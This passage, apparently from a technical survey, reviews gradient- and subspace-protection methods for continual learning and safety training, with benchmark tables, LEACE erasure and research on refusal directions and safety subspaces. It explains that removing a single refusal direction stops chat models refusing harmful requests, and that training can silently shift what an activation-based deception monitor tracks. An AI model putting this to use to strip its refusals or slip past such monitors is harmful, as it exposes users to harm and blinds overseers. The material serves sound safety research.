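OGPSA also has to keep recomputing its gradients during training. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5 7B, which they trained to prefer the safer of two answers using direct preference optimization. SimpleQA tests models on short factual questions, and StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests.

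| Gradients recomputed | Resistance to harmful requests | Factual questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8% | 3.3% | 64.3% |
| No projection | 63.6% | 1.6% | 63.2% |
| Never | 65.1% | 1.5% | 60.8% |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0% | 2.9% | 61.9% |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6% | 3.4% | 63.4% |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6% | 3.5% | 59.9% |

When the gradients were computed only at the start of training, the projection did nothing to protect the model's score on factual questions. Recomputing them every five steps restored the original score. Recomputing them more often also made the model safer, but it is less clear why, since the projection only removes parts of the safety gradient. The scores for following instructions vary without a pattern, so differences of two or three points on that test probably mean little.

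Forgetting was worse when safety training had two stages, in which the model first imitated safe answers and then learned to prefer them. The next table compares OGPSA with two simpler remedies on Qwen. Replay mixes 10,000 general examples with the 10,000 safety examples. Weight averaging uses weights between the original and trained ones, and comes closest to testing whether changing the weights less overall would be enough.

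| | Resistance to harmful requests | Following instructions | Factual questions | Hard science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 34.2% |
| Two stages, no remedy | 95.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 31.0% |
| With replay | 73.2% | 56.9% | 3.5% | 28.5% |
| With weight averaging | 73.4% | 60.4% | 1.6% | 31.1% |
| With OGPSA | 97.1% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 31.3% |

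OGPSA is the only remedy here that recovers skills without giving up safety. The choice is less obvious on Llama 3.1 8B, where replay scored slightly higher than OGPSA on following instructions (59.2% against 57.7%), factual questions and hard science questions. But with replay the model resisted only 75.7% of harmful requests, compared with 94.5% with OGPSA. Sun and colleagues tested replay only with half general data and half safety data. A smaller share of general data would probably have reduced safety less, so the experiment doesn't show the best that replay can do.

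The protection was strongest for skills that resembled the reference examples. Qwen's score on factual questions recovered from 1.6% to 1.9% with only the helpfulness gradient, and to 3.2% with only the truthfulness gradient. Results were mixed for reasoning and general knowledge, which neither reference set represents directly. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, OGPSA raised Llama's score from 66.2% to 71.6% after preference training alone, but lowered Qwen's from 72.1% to 70.6% after both stages. Qwen's score on hard science questions improved by three points after preference training, but hardly at all after both stages. The main comparison has no coding test, although Sun and colleagues name coding among the abilities that safety training can damage.

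## How quickly the protected subspace uses up capacity

Niu and colleagues found that protecting more of a model's skills made its safety training less effective, probably because less room was left for it. A method that keeps adding protected directions has this problem with every new task. Its remaining capacity depends on how many directions are still free and how useful they are to the new task. The number of free directions is easy to calculate, but the useful ones tend to run short first.

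### Counting directions

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in language models with seven billion weights, has about 16.8 million weights. Protecting k input directions leaves (4,096 − k) × 4,096 free dimensions. Protecting k output directions as well leaves (4,096 − k)² free dimensions. The weaker constraint in Muon-OGD, which fixes only how protected inputs affect protected outputs, removes k² dimensions. The table shows the share of the layer's dimensions that each constraint removes.

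| Directions protected on each constrained side | Input side only | Both sides | Protected pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024% | 0.049% | 0.000006% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| 2,048 | 50% | 75% | 25% |

If every task adds 100 new input directions to the protected subspace, a layer with 4,096 inputs is full after about 41 tasks. If half of each task's 100 directions are already protected, the layer lasts for about 82 tasks. O-LoRA keeps the outputs of its adapters orthogonal, and a layer with 4,096 outputs has room for 512 such adapters of rank 8. Belieni and colleagues allowed up to 256 directions per unlearning request, so eight requests with no directions in common could fill a layer with 2,048 inputs.

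Orthogonal gradient descent removes only one dimension for each stored gradient. At 200 gradients per task, it would take about 84,000 tasks to use up 16.8 million dimensions. Networks trained this way still forget, because each stored gradient protects so little of what they have learned.

The estimate of 41 tasks assumes that every task adds the same number of directions. Saha and colleagues recorded how many gradient projection memory actually added in a layer with 784 inputs, over ten tasks of shuffled digits:

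| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New directions | 81 | 71 | 70 | 61 | 57 | 50 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 31 |

Later tasks add fewer directions because the protected subspace has grown, so new inputs overlap with it more by chance. The tasks don't become more alike, since each rearranges the pixels at random. If 40% of the space is already protected, roughly 40% of what an unrelated task needs is protected too. Each task should therefore take about a tenth (81/784) of the remaining space, which predicts that 66% of the layer would be protected after ten tasks. The actual figure was 69%, or 543 of 784 directions.

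By the same reasoning, unrelated tasks that each need 100 directions would leave about 36% of the 4,096-input layer free after 41 tasks. But the overlap that saves space also slows learning. When the network began its tenth task, 65% of this layer's directions were protected, so by chance alone about 65% of a typical new input's squared size lay in directions training could no longer use.

### Why learning slows before the space runs out

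Real tasks usually overlap by more than chance. In *BISECT*, Saliencro, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in a vision transformer whose layers have 768 inputs. They ranked each layer's input directions by how heavily earlier tasks used them. The top 10% of directions held 54.2% of the squared size of a new task's inputs, while the bottom 30%, where a null-space method would put its updates, held 5.5%.

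They also proved a limit on how fast a network can learn from such directions. Suppose an adapter has a fixed input factor P, as in InfLoRA, whose rows are perpendicular and of length one. Training changes only the output factor Q. Then

‖gradient for Q‖ ≤ ‖error signals‖ × √(squared size of the new inputs along the rows of P).

The gradient for Q is a sum of products of an error signal δ and a reduced input Px. The size of a matrix product is at most the product of its factors' sizes, so if the new inputs have almost no component along the rows of P, the gradient is small however wrong the network's answers are. Saliencro and colleagues call this spectral starvation.

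In the two-weight example at the start, the new input (0.6, 0.8) has 0.8² = 64% of its squared size along the only free direction, (0, 1). The error is 1.8, so the bound is 1.8 × √0.64 = 1.44, which is exactly the size of the projected gradient. The step's effect on the new output is multiplied by the same 0.8 component again, so the step closed 64% of the gap rather than 80%. Progress per step is therefore proportional to the free share, although the gradient shrinks only with its square root.

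With a free share of 5.5%, a step on a single example would close only 5.5% of the gap, as if the old and new inputs were 14 degrees apart. An energy threshold can have a similar effect. If gradient projection memory protects 97% of the squared size of the old inputs, a new task with similar inputs can learn from only about 3% of the squared size of its own inputs.

The bound limits the size of the gradient, not what the network can eventually learn. A higher learning rate can compensate for a small gradient, and Adam does so automatically. But the weights must then move further to change the output by the same amount, about 4.3 times as far when the free share is 5.5%. Measured null spaces are only approximate, so longer moves also cause more leakage. Saliencro and colleagues trained using gradient descent with momentum for 20 passes over each task's data, which may have made slow learning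 look worse than it would with Adam.

Yu, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, directly tested this in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer that passes image features to the language model in LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images. They trained the layer on six tasks in turn and let each task change the weights along only 128 input directions. When these were the directions that earlier tasks had used least, backward transfer was only −1.7 points, but final accuracy was 61.0%. These figures imply that accuracy just after training on each task averaged about 62%, compared with 78% for unrestricted training of the whole layer.

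This result arose because the least-used directions were of little use to the new tasks. Lack of space can't explain it, since five earlier tasks with 128 directions each could have changed the weights along at most 640 of the 4,096 directions.

O-LoRA ended 8.5 points behind separate models on 15 tasks, and a lack of space doesn't explain that gap either. At rank 8, fifteen adapters write to at most 120 of the 1,024 output directions in T5-large, or 12%. Spectral starvation doesn't explain it, because O-LoRA constrains only the output side and its adapters can read any input direction. The penalty may have failed to prevent some forgetting, which would account for part of the gap.

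### Conflicting measurements of the space left

Three studies suggest that capacity runs out at very different speeds. Saha and colleagues report that gradient projection memory had constrained 78% of the gradient space after five dissimilar image datasets. Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, found that their unlearning method ran out of new directions near its sixteenth task. But Jo and Kim (2025), in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, conclude that NuSA-CL doesn't exhaust its null space. After ten tasks, the layer they describe as the fullest still had more than 300 free directions.

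Most of the conflict comes from what each group counted.

| | Gradient projection memory | Continual unlearning | NuSA-CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs per layer | 20 to 1,440 | 64 | 512 or 768 |
| What counts as used | Directions that hold 96.5% of the squared size of sampled inputs | Four directions for each earlier task | Directions that hold 95% of the squared size of the current weights |
| Tasks learned | 5 | 16 | 10 |
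| Space left | 22% | 23 of 64 directions (36%) | 193 of 512 directions (38%) in the fullest layer |

The unlearning experiment, which Rahulamathavan and colleagues describe as saturated, had almost the same share of directions left as the fullest layer of NuSA-CL. (Jo and Kim's figure of more than 300 comes from a wider layer in the part of the model that processes images, where 314 of 768 directions were free. A layer in the part that processes text had fewer directions free and a smaller share free.) Relative to the size of each update, the unlearning method had more space. Its 23 directions could hold five more updates of rank 4, while 193 directions could hold only one more separate update at NuSA-CL's maximum rank of 128.

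The 78% figure for gradient projection memory is the share of the maximum possible memory that the stored directions filled across the whole network. Three wide layers account for 69% of that maximum, so the figure is a poor guide to how full the narrow layers are. On the shuffled digits, a layer with 100 inputs was full after six tasks, and training could not change its weights after that. The network still learned the last four tasks because its first layer had room. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, one layer was 92% full when the whole network was 55% full.

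Narrow layers fill up fast because a single task takes up a larger share of their directions. The first set of shuffled digits used 81 of 784 directions in the first layer (10%) but 60 of 100 in the second. Saha and colleagues set the threshold at 95% for the first layer and 99% for the second, which explains part of the difference.

How full the memory is doesn't tell us how well the network is learning, as the next table shows. On CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet, the network forgot almost nothing, so its gap to joint training must come from learning each task less well. On the shuffled digits, forgetting accounts for nearly all of the gap, and on the five datasets it is enough to explain the whole of a very small one. (MiniImageNet is a set of photographs in 100 classes.)

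| | Memory filled | Gradient projection memory | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 55% | 72.5% | 79.6% |
| Shuffled digits, 10 tasks | 69% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | 76% | 60.4% | 69.5% |
| Five datasets, 5 tasks | 78% | 91.2% | 91.5% |

The five datasets filled the most memory and lost the least accuracy. Dissimilar tasks share few directions, so they use up space quickly, but the remaining directions are still useful for later tasks. Similar tasks fill the memory slowly, but later tasks need many of the directions that are already protected. Some of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet, though, is probably due to the benefit of joint training itself.

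In a continual unlearning experiment, Rahulamathavan and colleagues removed 30 classes, one at a time, from a network trained on CIFAR-100. They changed only its final layer, which has 64 inputs, using a rank-4 adapter for each class. Sixteen mutually orthogonal adapters should have used up all 64 input directions, but the number of free directions levelled off at about 23, and the paper doesn't explain why. This implies that each adapter took up about 2.6 new directions on average instead of four, perhaps because removing one class doesn't need all four.

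Unlearning became weak well before the method reached that limit. A network that had completely forgotten a class would classify almost none of its images correctly, but this network got 33.8% of images from the deleted classes right after five tasks and 48.4% after ten. Accuracy on the remaining classes stayed near 58% throughout. Even at four directions per task, ten tasks would have left 24 directions free, more than a third of the space.

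**NuSA-CL.** Jo and Kim applied NuSA-CL to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Before each task, the method decomposes the current weights and confines the update to input and output directions along which the weights are small, much as OPLoRA does. It treats these directions as free, but small weights don't show whether earlier tasks depend on them. A small but important update can leave a direction below the cutoff, so the method still counts it as free at the next decomposition, and the next task can overwrite what was learned there.

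The results suggest that this happened. Accuracy on the first of eleven tasks, identifying types of aircraft, rose from 24.3% to 49.7% with training, then fell to 35.0% by the end of the sequence, so the model lost more than half of what it had gained. Over the first ten tasks, the number of free directions in the image layer mentioned above fell only from 321 to 314. Ordinary LoRA forgot more and left the number at 320. The count therefore changes little with either learning or forgetting.

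The same problem affects Jo and Kim's longer test, in which CLIP learned CIFAR-100 two classes at a time. The free share of that image layer was 41.74% before the first step and 41.71% before the fiftieth. They take this as evidence that their updates don't use up the null space, but the updates could also have been too small to register. Final accuracy was 71.9%, six points above CLIP's accuracy without this training.

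Their results provide some evidence against starvation. At rank 128, tasks trained in the weakest directions reached 85.2% accuracy immediately after training, and tasks trained in the strongest reached 85.5%. At rank 32, the figures were 78.1% and 79.7%. Directions that are weak in the weights may still be strong in the new inputs, and the experiments used a version of Adam, which enlarges small gradients.

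For a given network and set of tasks, the threshold can determine whether a layer looks nearly empty or nearly full. AlphaEdit's absolute threshold left all but a few dozen directions free in Llama 3 8B. On CIFAR-100, Saha and colleagues raised their threshold from 97% to 99.7% over the ten tasks. One layer gained 16 protected directions in the sixth task and 56 in the ninth, so some of the growth came from the stricter threshold rather than from the tasks.

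In *Learning in the Null Space*, Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026) usually treat a direction as free if it holds no more than a millionth of the inputs' squared size. The network forgot almost as much as it would without protection when this limit was much looser, and it struggled to learn when the limit was much stricter. For NuSA-CL, cutoffs between 80% and 99% gave nearly the same final accuracy, but a cutoff of 99.9% lowered it from 82.8% to 79.2%.

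### Scaled gradient projection

Gradient projection memory blocks every stored direction completely, even one that old inputs barely use. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, block each direction in proportion to its importance. A direction with singular value σ gets the importance

λ = (α + 1)σ / (ασ + σ_max),

where σ_max is the layer's largest singular value and α is a setting. The method removes a share λ of the gradient along that direction and lets the rest through. The strongest direction has an importance of 1, so the method still blocks it completely.

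In the earlier example, the squared singular values are 90 and 8. With α = 1, the weaker direction has an importance of 0.46, so 54% of the gradient along it passes. With α = 10, only 18% passes, and as α grows, the method approaches ordinary gradient projection memory.

Importance adds up over tasks until it reaches 1. If a second task used the weaker direction just as heavily, the direction's importance at α = 1 would rise to 0.92, and a third such task would raise it to 1, blocking the direction completely. After 20 tasks, the method had completely blocked only 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier in one network and 37% in another.

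On CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.1%, and accuracy on each task just after training rose by about five points. The price was about one point of forgetting. Training took up to 17% longer, and the importance values added only 0.1% to the memory. Saha and Roy also trained a network to play six Atari games in turn, where scaling earned 12% more total reward than full projection. (They had to project Adam's final step in these experiments, because projecting the gradient before Adam caused catastrophic forgetting.)

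Scaling helps less when the tasks are dissimilar. Pham and colleagues repeated the main comparisons and also included trust region gradient projection (TRGP), a 2022 method. Each cell gives average accuracy, then backward transfer in points.

| | CIFAR-100 | Five datasets | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection memory | 71.6%, −0.3 | 90.6%, −1.2 | 63.6%, −1.4 |
| Scaled gradient projection | 76.0%, −1.2 | 90.5%, −1.8 | 64.5%, −0.5 |
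| TRGP | 75.2%, +0.1 | 92.8%, −0.1 | 62.7%, −1.2 |

On the five datasets, scaling increased forgetting without improving accuracy. This fits with the small gap to joint training that Saha and colleagues found on the same datasets, since new tasks benefit little from directions they rarely use. The differences on MiniImageNet are within the variation between runs.

### Reopening directions for related tasks

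For each layer, TRGP reopens the protected subspaces of earlier tasks only if they contain a large part of the new task's gradient. It treats these subspaces as a trust region and learns a small scaling matrix that changes how the new task uses the existing weights there. The shared weights still change only in the free directions, so old tasks still use the weights they were trained with. That would explain why TRGP had almost no forgetting on CIFAR-100 and the five datasets.

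TRGP needs separate scaling matrices for each task, and the network has to know which task an input belongs to before it can apply them. In Saha and Roy's comparison, TRGP took up to 78% longer to train than gradient projection memory and used up to ten times as much extra memory. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.5%, slightly below that of scaled projection. TRGP did best on the five datasets, even though it is meant for related tasks. This may be because two of the datasets consist of digits and because the separate matrices give each task some extra capacity.

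### Choosing directions by benefit and cost

Two methods from 2026 no longer treat the null space as the natural place to learn. Yu and colleagues look for the low-rank update that helps the new task most within a fixed budget for disturbing old responses:

maximise −⟨G, ΔW⟩, subject to rank(ΔW) ≤ r and the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over old inputs ≤ ε²,

where G is the new task's gradient. (They also add a small penalty for changing the weights at all.) In a simple case where the directions don't interact, the best ones have the highest ratio of squared gradient to old use.

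| Direction | New task's gradient | Average squared size of old inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A null-space method would choose C, which old inputs use least, and a method that follows the gradient would choose A. For the same disturbance, B reduces the new task's loss twice as much as A and 20 times as much as C.

BISECT uses a similar ratio but measures the benefit by the size of the new inputs instead of the gradient. Saliencro and colleagues compared ways of choosing 32 directions, and Yu and colleagues compared ways of choosing 128. The table shows final accuracy. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify.

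| Directions chosen | BISECT, ImageNet-R | BISECT, ImageNet-A | Yu and colleagues, six LLaVA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.3% | 53.6% | 65.4% |
| Least used by old tasks | 74.6% | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Most important to the new task | 76.8% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| Best ratio of benefit to cost | 79.3% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

Choosing by ratio did best in every case, but the two groups disagree about whether the least-used directions are better than random ones, probably because they trained differently. Yu and colleagues also penalised disturbance to old responses during training, so even random directions had some protection. Their backward transfer with random directions was −7.3 points, compared with −25.2 for unprotected LoRA. The least-used directions could reduce forgetting only a little further, and they reduced learning by more than that. Saliencro and colleagues made this comparison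 without such a penalty, so avoiding old inputs mattered more.

The case against null-space methods is weaker than it appears from BISECT's main results. In the main comparison on ImageNet-A, InfLoRA reached only 49.4% accuracy, below the 53.0% for LoRA with no protection at all. When Saliencro and colleagues used InfLoRA's rule to choose directions within their own training procedure, accuracy was 57.2%. Much of InfLoRA's poor result must therefore come from differences in training other than how it chooses directions.

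These methods accept some forgetting and never close any direction completely, so they don't run out of directions in the usual sense. On a separate sequence of eight tasks, the model trained by Yu and colleagues still classified 86.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly after the sixth task, but only 66.5% by the end. A stronger penalty during the seventh task raised that final figure to 77.5%. Their method also relies on freezing everything before the layer it trains, so that its record of old inputs stays accurate.

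BISECT reserves part of its adapter for directions that old and new tasks share, and scales down the change along each one before adding it to the weights. The fraction it keeps is the new task's use of that direction divided by the total use by all tasks so far, including the new one. If eleven tasks used a direction equally, the eleventh would keep 1/11 of its change there, so heavily shared directions still become harder to change as more tasks use them.

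## Whether one concept has a subspace of its own

The methods described so far protect a task, a set of facts or a broad kind of behaviour, but a developer might want to protect only one concept. Suppose a monitor computes the dot product w · x of a fixed direction w with a language model's activation x, and raises an alarm when the result is high because high values have so far coincided with deception. If further training changes how the model represents deception, the score may start to track something else, and someone looking only at the score would not notice. A reward or goal defined on an internal direction has the same weakness, and training would keep pushing the score up even if the direction's meaning had changed.

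Protecting one input direction takes up very little of a layer's capacity. It is harder to find a direction, or a small subspace, worth protecting. It would have to meet three requirements:

1. The directions carry the concept, so activations along them differ reliably depending on whether the concept is present.
2. Changing the activations along them changes the behaviour that depends on the concept.
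3. Unrelated learning hardly uses them, so protecting them costs little.

The second requirement matters even for a monitor, because a model can carry information that it never uses. Protecting that information would keep the monitor's readings steady while the model's behaviour changed.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose similar criteria for "safety regions", sets of weights that supposedly control whether a model behaves safely. They add that different datasets about the same behaviour should lead to the same region, which is a useful check on the first requirement.

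### How researchers find candidate directions

The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers record activations for examples with and without the concept, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction includes every average difference between the two sets, whatever its cause. For example, if the concept is harmfulness and the harmful requests are also longer than the harmless ones, the direction will partly reflect length.

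A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the concept from w · x plus a constant. If a trained probe works on new examples, the concept can be predicted linearly from the activations, but the model itself may not use it in that form. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erased information about parts of speech from one layer at a time in BERT, an older language model. The erasure did the most damage in layer 11, although probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers.

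Their erasure method, also called LEACE, rests on a theorem. No linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. For a concept with two values, let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the activations. LEACE then replaces x with

x − ((s · (x − μ)) / (s · d)) d, where s = Σ⁻¹d.

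For example, suppose μ is zero, d is (1, 0) and Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then s is (1, −1), and LEACE changes the activation (3, 1) to (1, 1). An orthogonal projection would change it to (0, 1). This also removes the difference between the classes, but the average squared change is twice as large. LEACE changes less because it keeps the part of the first number that the second predicts, which has nothing to do with the concept.

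The example also shows that a concept can have two directions, since the formula uses s to read the concept and d to remove it. A monitor needs a good direction for reading the concept, and an experiment that adds the concept to an activation needs a good direction for writing it.

The method also affects how large a concept's subspace appears to be. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept, after activations are rescaled to vary equally in all directions. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. An older method that trains one probe after another removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information. Protecting all 360 would needlessly take up nearly half the layer's dimensions.

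Even perfect linear erasure can leave some information. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 the rest. Both groups average 0, but if we pick one member from each at random, the one from the second group scores higher two-thirds of the time. A non-linear classifier could also tell the groups apart.

Erasure can test the second requirement. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. So the model relies heavily on this information. That reliance also means almost any training on text would use parts of speech, so they probably fail the third requirement.

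A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a large dictionary. Many features each seem to correspond to a single concept, but researchers still have to work out which concept and test whether the feature affects behaviour. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that such features can recover a safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while methods that work on the raw activations cannot. The proof assumes that activations are sparse combinations of concept directions plus noise.

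### Refusal as a single direction

The best evidence for compact concept directions comes from refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several positions just after the instruction. They then picked the direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples while changing little else.

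Removing this direction from the activations in every layer stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly changed other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and grade-school maths changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

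This is strong evidence for the second requirement but weaker evidence for the third. The selection procedure favoured directions with few side effects. More importantly, the benchmarks show that the models' existing skills don't need the direction, but new training might still use it. Arditi and colleagues also say that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

### Several directions and cones

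Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. Their loss is low when adding a direction causes refusals and removing it prevents them without changing the answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than difference-of-means directions. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it to 56.7.

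They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all control refusal too. These combinations form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though the higher-dimensional cones contained more directions that worked poorly. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family supported higher-dimensional cones.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Suppose a layer adds the first number of its input to the second, so that (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). If the first number is set to 0 beforehand, the second comes out as 0 instead of 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction in real models weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Protecting a concept in one layer therefore also means protecting whatever earlier layers use to compute it.

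Wollschläger and colleagues then found directions that barely affect each other in any layer, which they called representationally independent. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference-of-means direction, so refusal seems to involve several mechanisms. Protecting five input directions would still take up only 0.12% of the input space of a layer with 4,096 inputs. The main difficulty is knowing when the list of directions is complete, because the search may have missed some.

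The direction also depends on which examples are used to compute it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of requests that treat the model as human. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Each made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, though the wording of the refusals differed. Differences between directions are hard to detect when each is added strongly enough to make the model refuse almost everything.

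Removing directions revealed larger differences. The table shows the share of refused requests that the models stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87% | 70% | 81% |

(The low figures for single kinds conflict with the paper's text, in which removing the general safety direction nearly ended refusals of safety-related requests.)

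Averaging can help explain why the mixture worked so much better. If 11 directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with all the others, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each, because the shared part adds up while the specific parts partly cancel. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a similar structure, with a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few. A direction from a narrow sample could therefore miss much of what a developer wants to protect.

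### The safety-subspace study

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a broader assumption behind defences such as Safe LoRA, that safety training changes the weights within a subspace of its own. They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families with between one and seven billion weights. For each weight matrix, they took the same difference as Safe LoRA, the aligned (safety-trained) version minus the base version. The strongest directions of this difference formed the candidate safety subspace. (The text calls them right singular vectors, but the formula uses left ones, so they are output directions.)

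They then trained each aligned model further on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. One control used a random selection of directions from the same difference, and the other used the strongest directions of a random matrix. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update.

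The share of each update's squared size inside the subspace grew only in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for the controls. But changes along the top directions had more effect than changes of the same size along random ones. They improved maths more after maths training and made the model more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to changes along these directions whatever it is learning.

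Their figures suggest the effect isn't quite even. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 2.61, so 52% of the increase remained. The next table averages this share over the five models, with half the directions kept in each case.

| Directions kept | Maths improvement retained | Increase in harmfulness retained |
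|---|---|---|
| Top half of the alignment difference | 47% | 54% |
| Random half of the alignment difference | 33% | 32% |
| Top half of a random matrix | 35% | 30% |

The top half of the directions retained 14 points more of the maths improvement and 22 points more of the harmfulness than a random half of the same directions. The difference may be partly noise, because some of the original maths gains were only a few points. Even if the difference is real, the subspace keeps almost half of the maths improvement, so it is far from specific to safety.

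In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove what a model had learned from harmful examples. They trained it on a mix of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. As they removed more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

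Only the paper's graphs show these results. Its tables for the mixed data have captions that describe keeping the subspace, but the surrounding text describes removing it. The captions are probably right, since the scores approach those of full fine-tuning as the number of directions grows. The tables suggest a similar bias toward harmful learning in the top directions. The top half of the directions retained 38% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 24% for a random half. Both retained a little under 40% of the maths improvement.

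Ponkshe and colleagues next looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights by comparing the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q and R are perpendicular directions of length one that span two subspaces with k and m dimensions, the overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m).

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces of dimensions k and m in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k, m)/d.

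Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. Harmful training overlapped most with maths training, which may partly be because both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. If a common safety subspace existed, one would expect the most overlap between harmful training and alignment, since they push safety in opposite directions.

They repeated these tests with base models they had trained only on safe answers, to separate safety from the rest of alignment. This time the safety update overlapped most with maths training. But the safety training hardly worked, reducing Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developers' aligned version scored 1.74. The resulting update may therefore be weak evidence of how a safe model represents safety.

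Finally, they compared the activations produced by 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. In further checks on the weight experiments, they found no sign that the projections had damaged general knowledge or caused widespread over-refusal. Restricting the projection to single layers of one model didn't separate safety from maths either.

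### What a small direction could hide from these tests

The overlap measure averages over every dimension of a subspace. If two 200-dimensional subspaces share one direction and otherwise overlap only by chance, the shared direction raises the overlap by less than 0.005. Refusal could therefore depend on that direction even though it barely changes the measured overlap.

A more basic limitation of the activation test is that a subspace ignores signs. Suppose all harmful prompts produce activations near +3 along one direction, and all harmless prompts produce activations near −3. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, yet a linear probe could separate them perfectly. The theorem behind LEACE shows that linear prediction depends on differences between class means, which this measure doesn't compare. High overlap is therefore no evidence against a concept direction like the one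 for refusal.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist, and write that steering experiments show local control over one version of a model, on one range of prompts. They reject the stronger assumption that safety has a stable subspace of its own that one can edit without affecting other abilities. So their results don't contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, and a monitor for one concept doesn't depend on the assumption they reject.

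Their projections also constrain only the output side. Some successful defences use other subspaces. GuardSpace, for example, keeps an adapter from responding to the input directions that harmful prompts use. Such a method can work even if those directions aren't exclusive to safety, as long as the new task has enough other directions to learn from.

Kim and colleagues accept that safety is entangled with other abilities in the usual weight coordinates, but argue that it is easier to protect in coordinates based on the model's activations during refusals. In one comparison on a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, and 14.7% with 10% of the coefficients in the new coordinates frozen. The advantage was much smaller on Llama 2 7B Chat.

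On the chat model, freezing 1% of the new coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%. This could mean that safety is highly concentrated in the new coordinates, or that the change of coordinates helps by itself, because Adam takes different steps in different coordinates. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether different datasets find the same region

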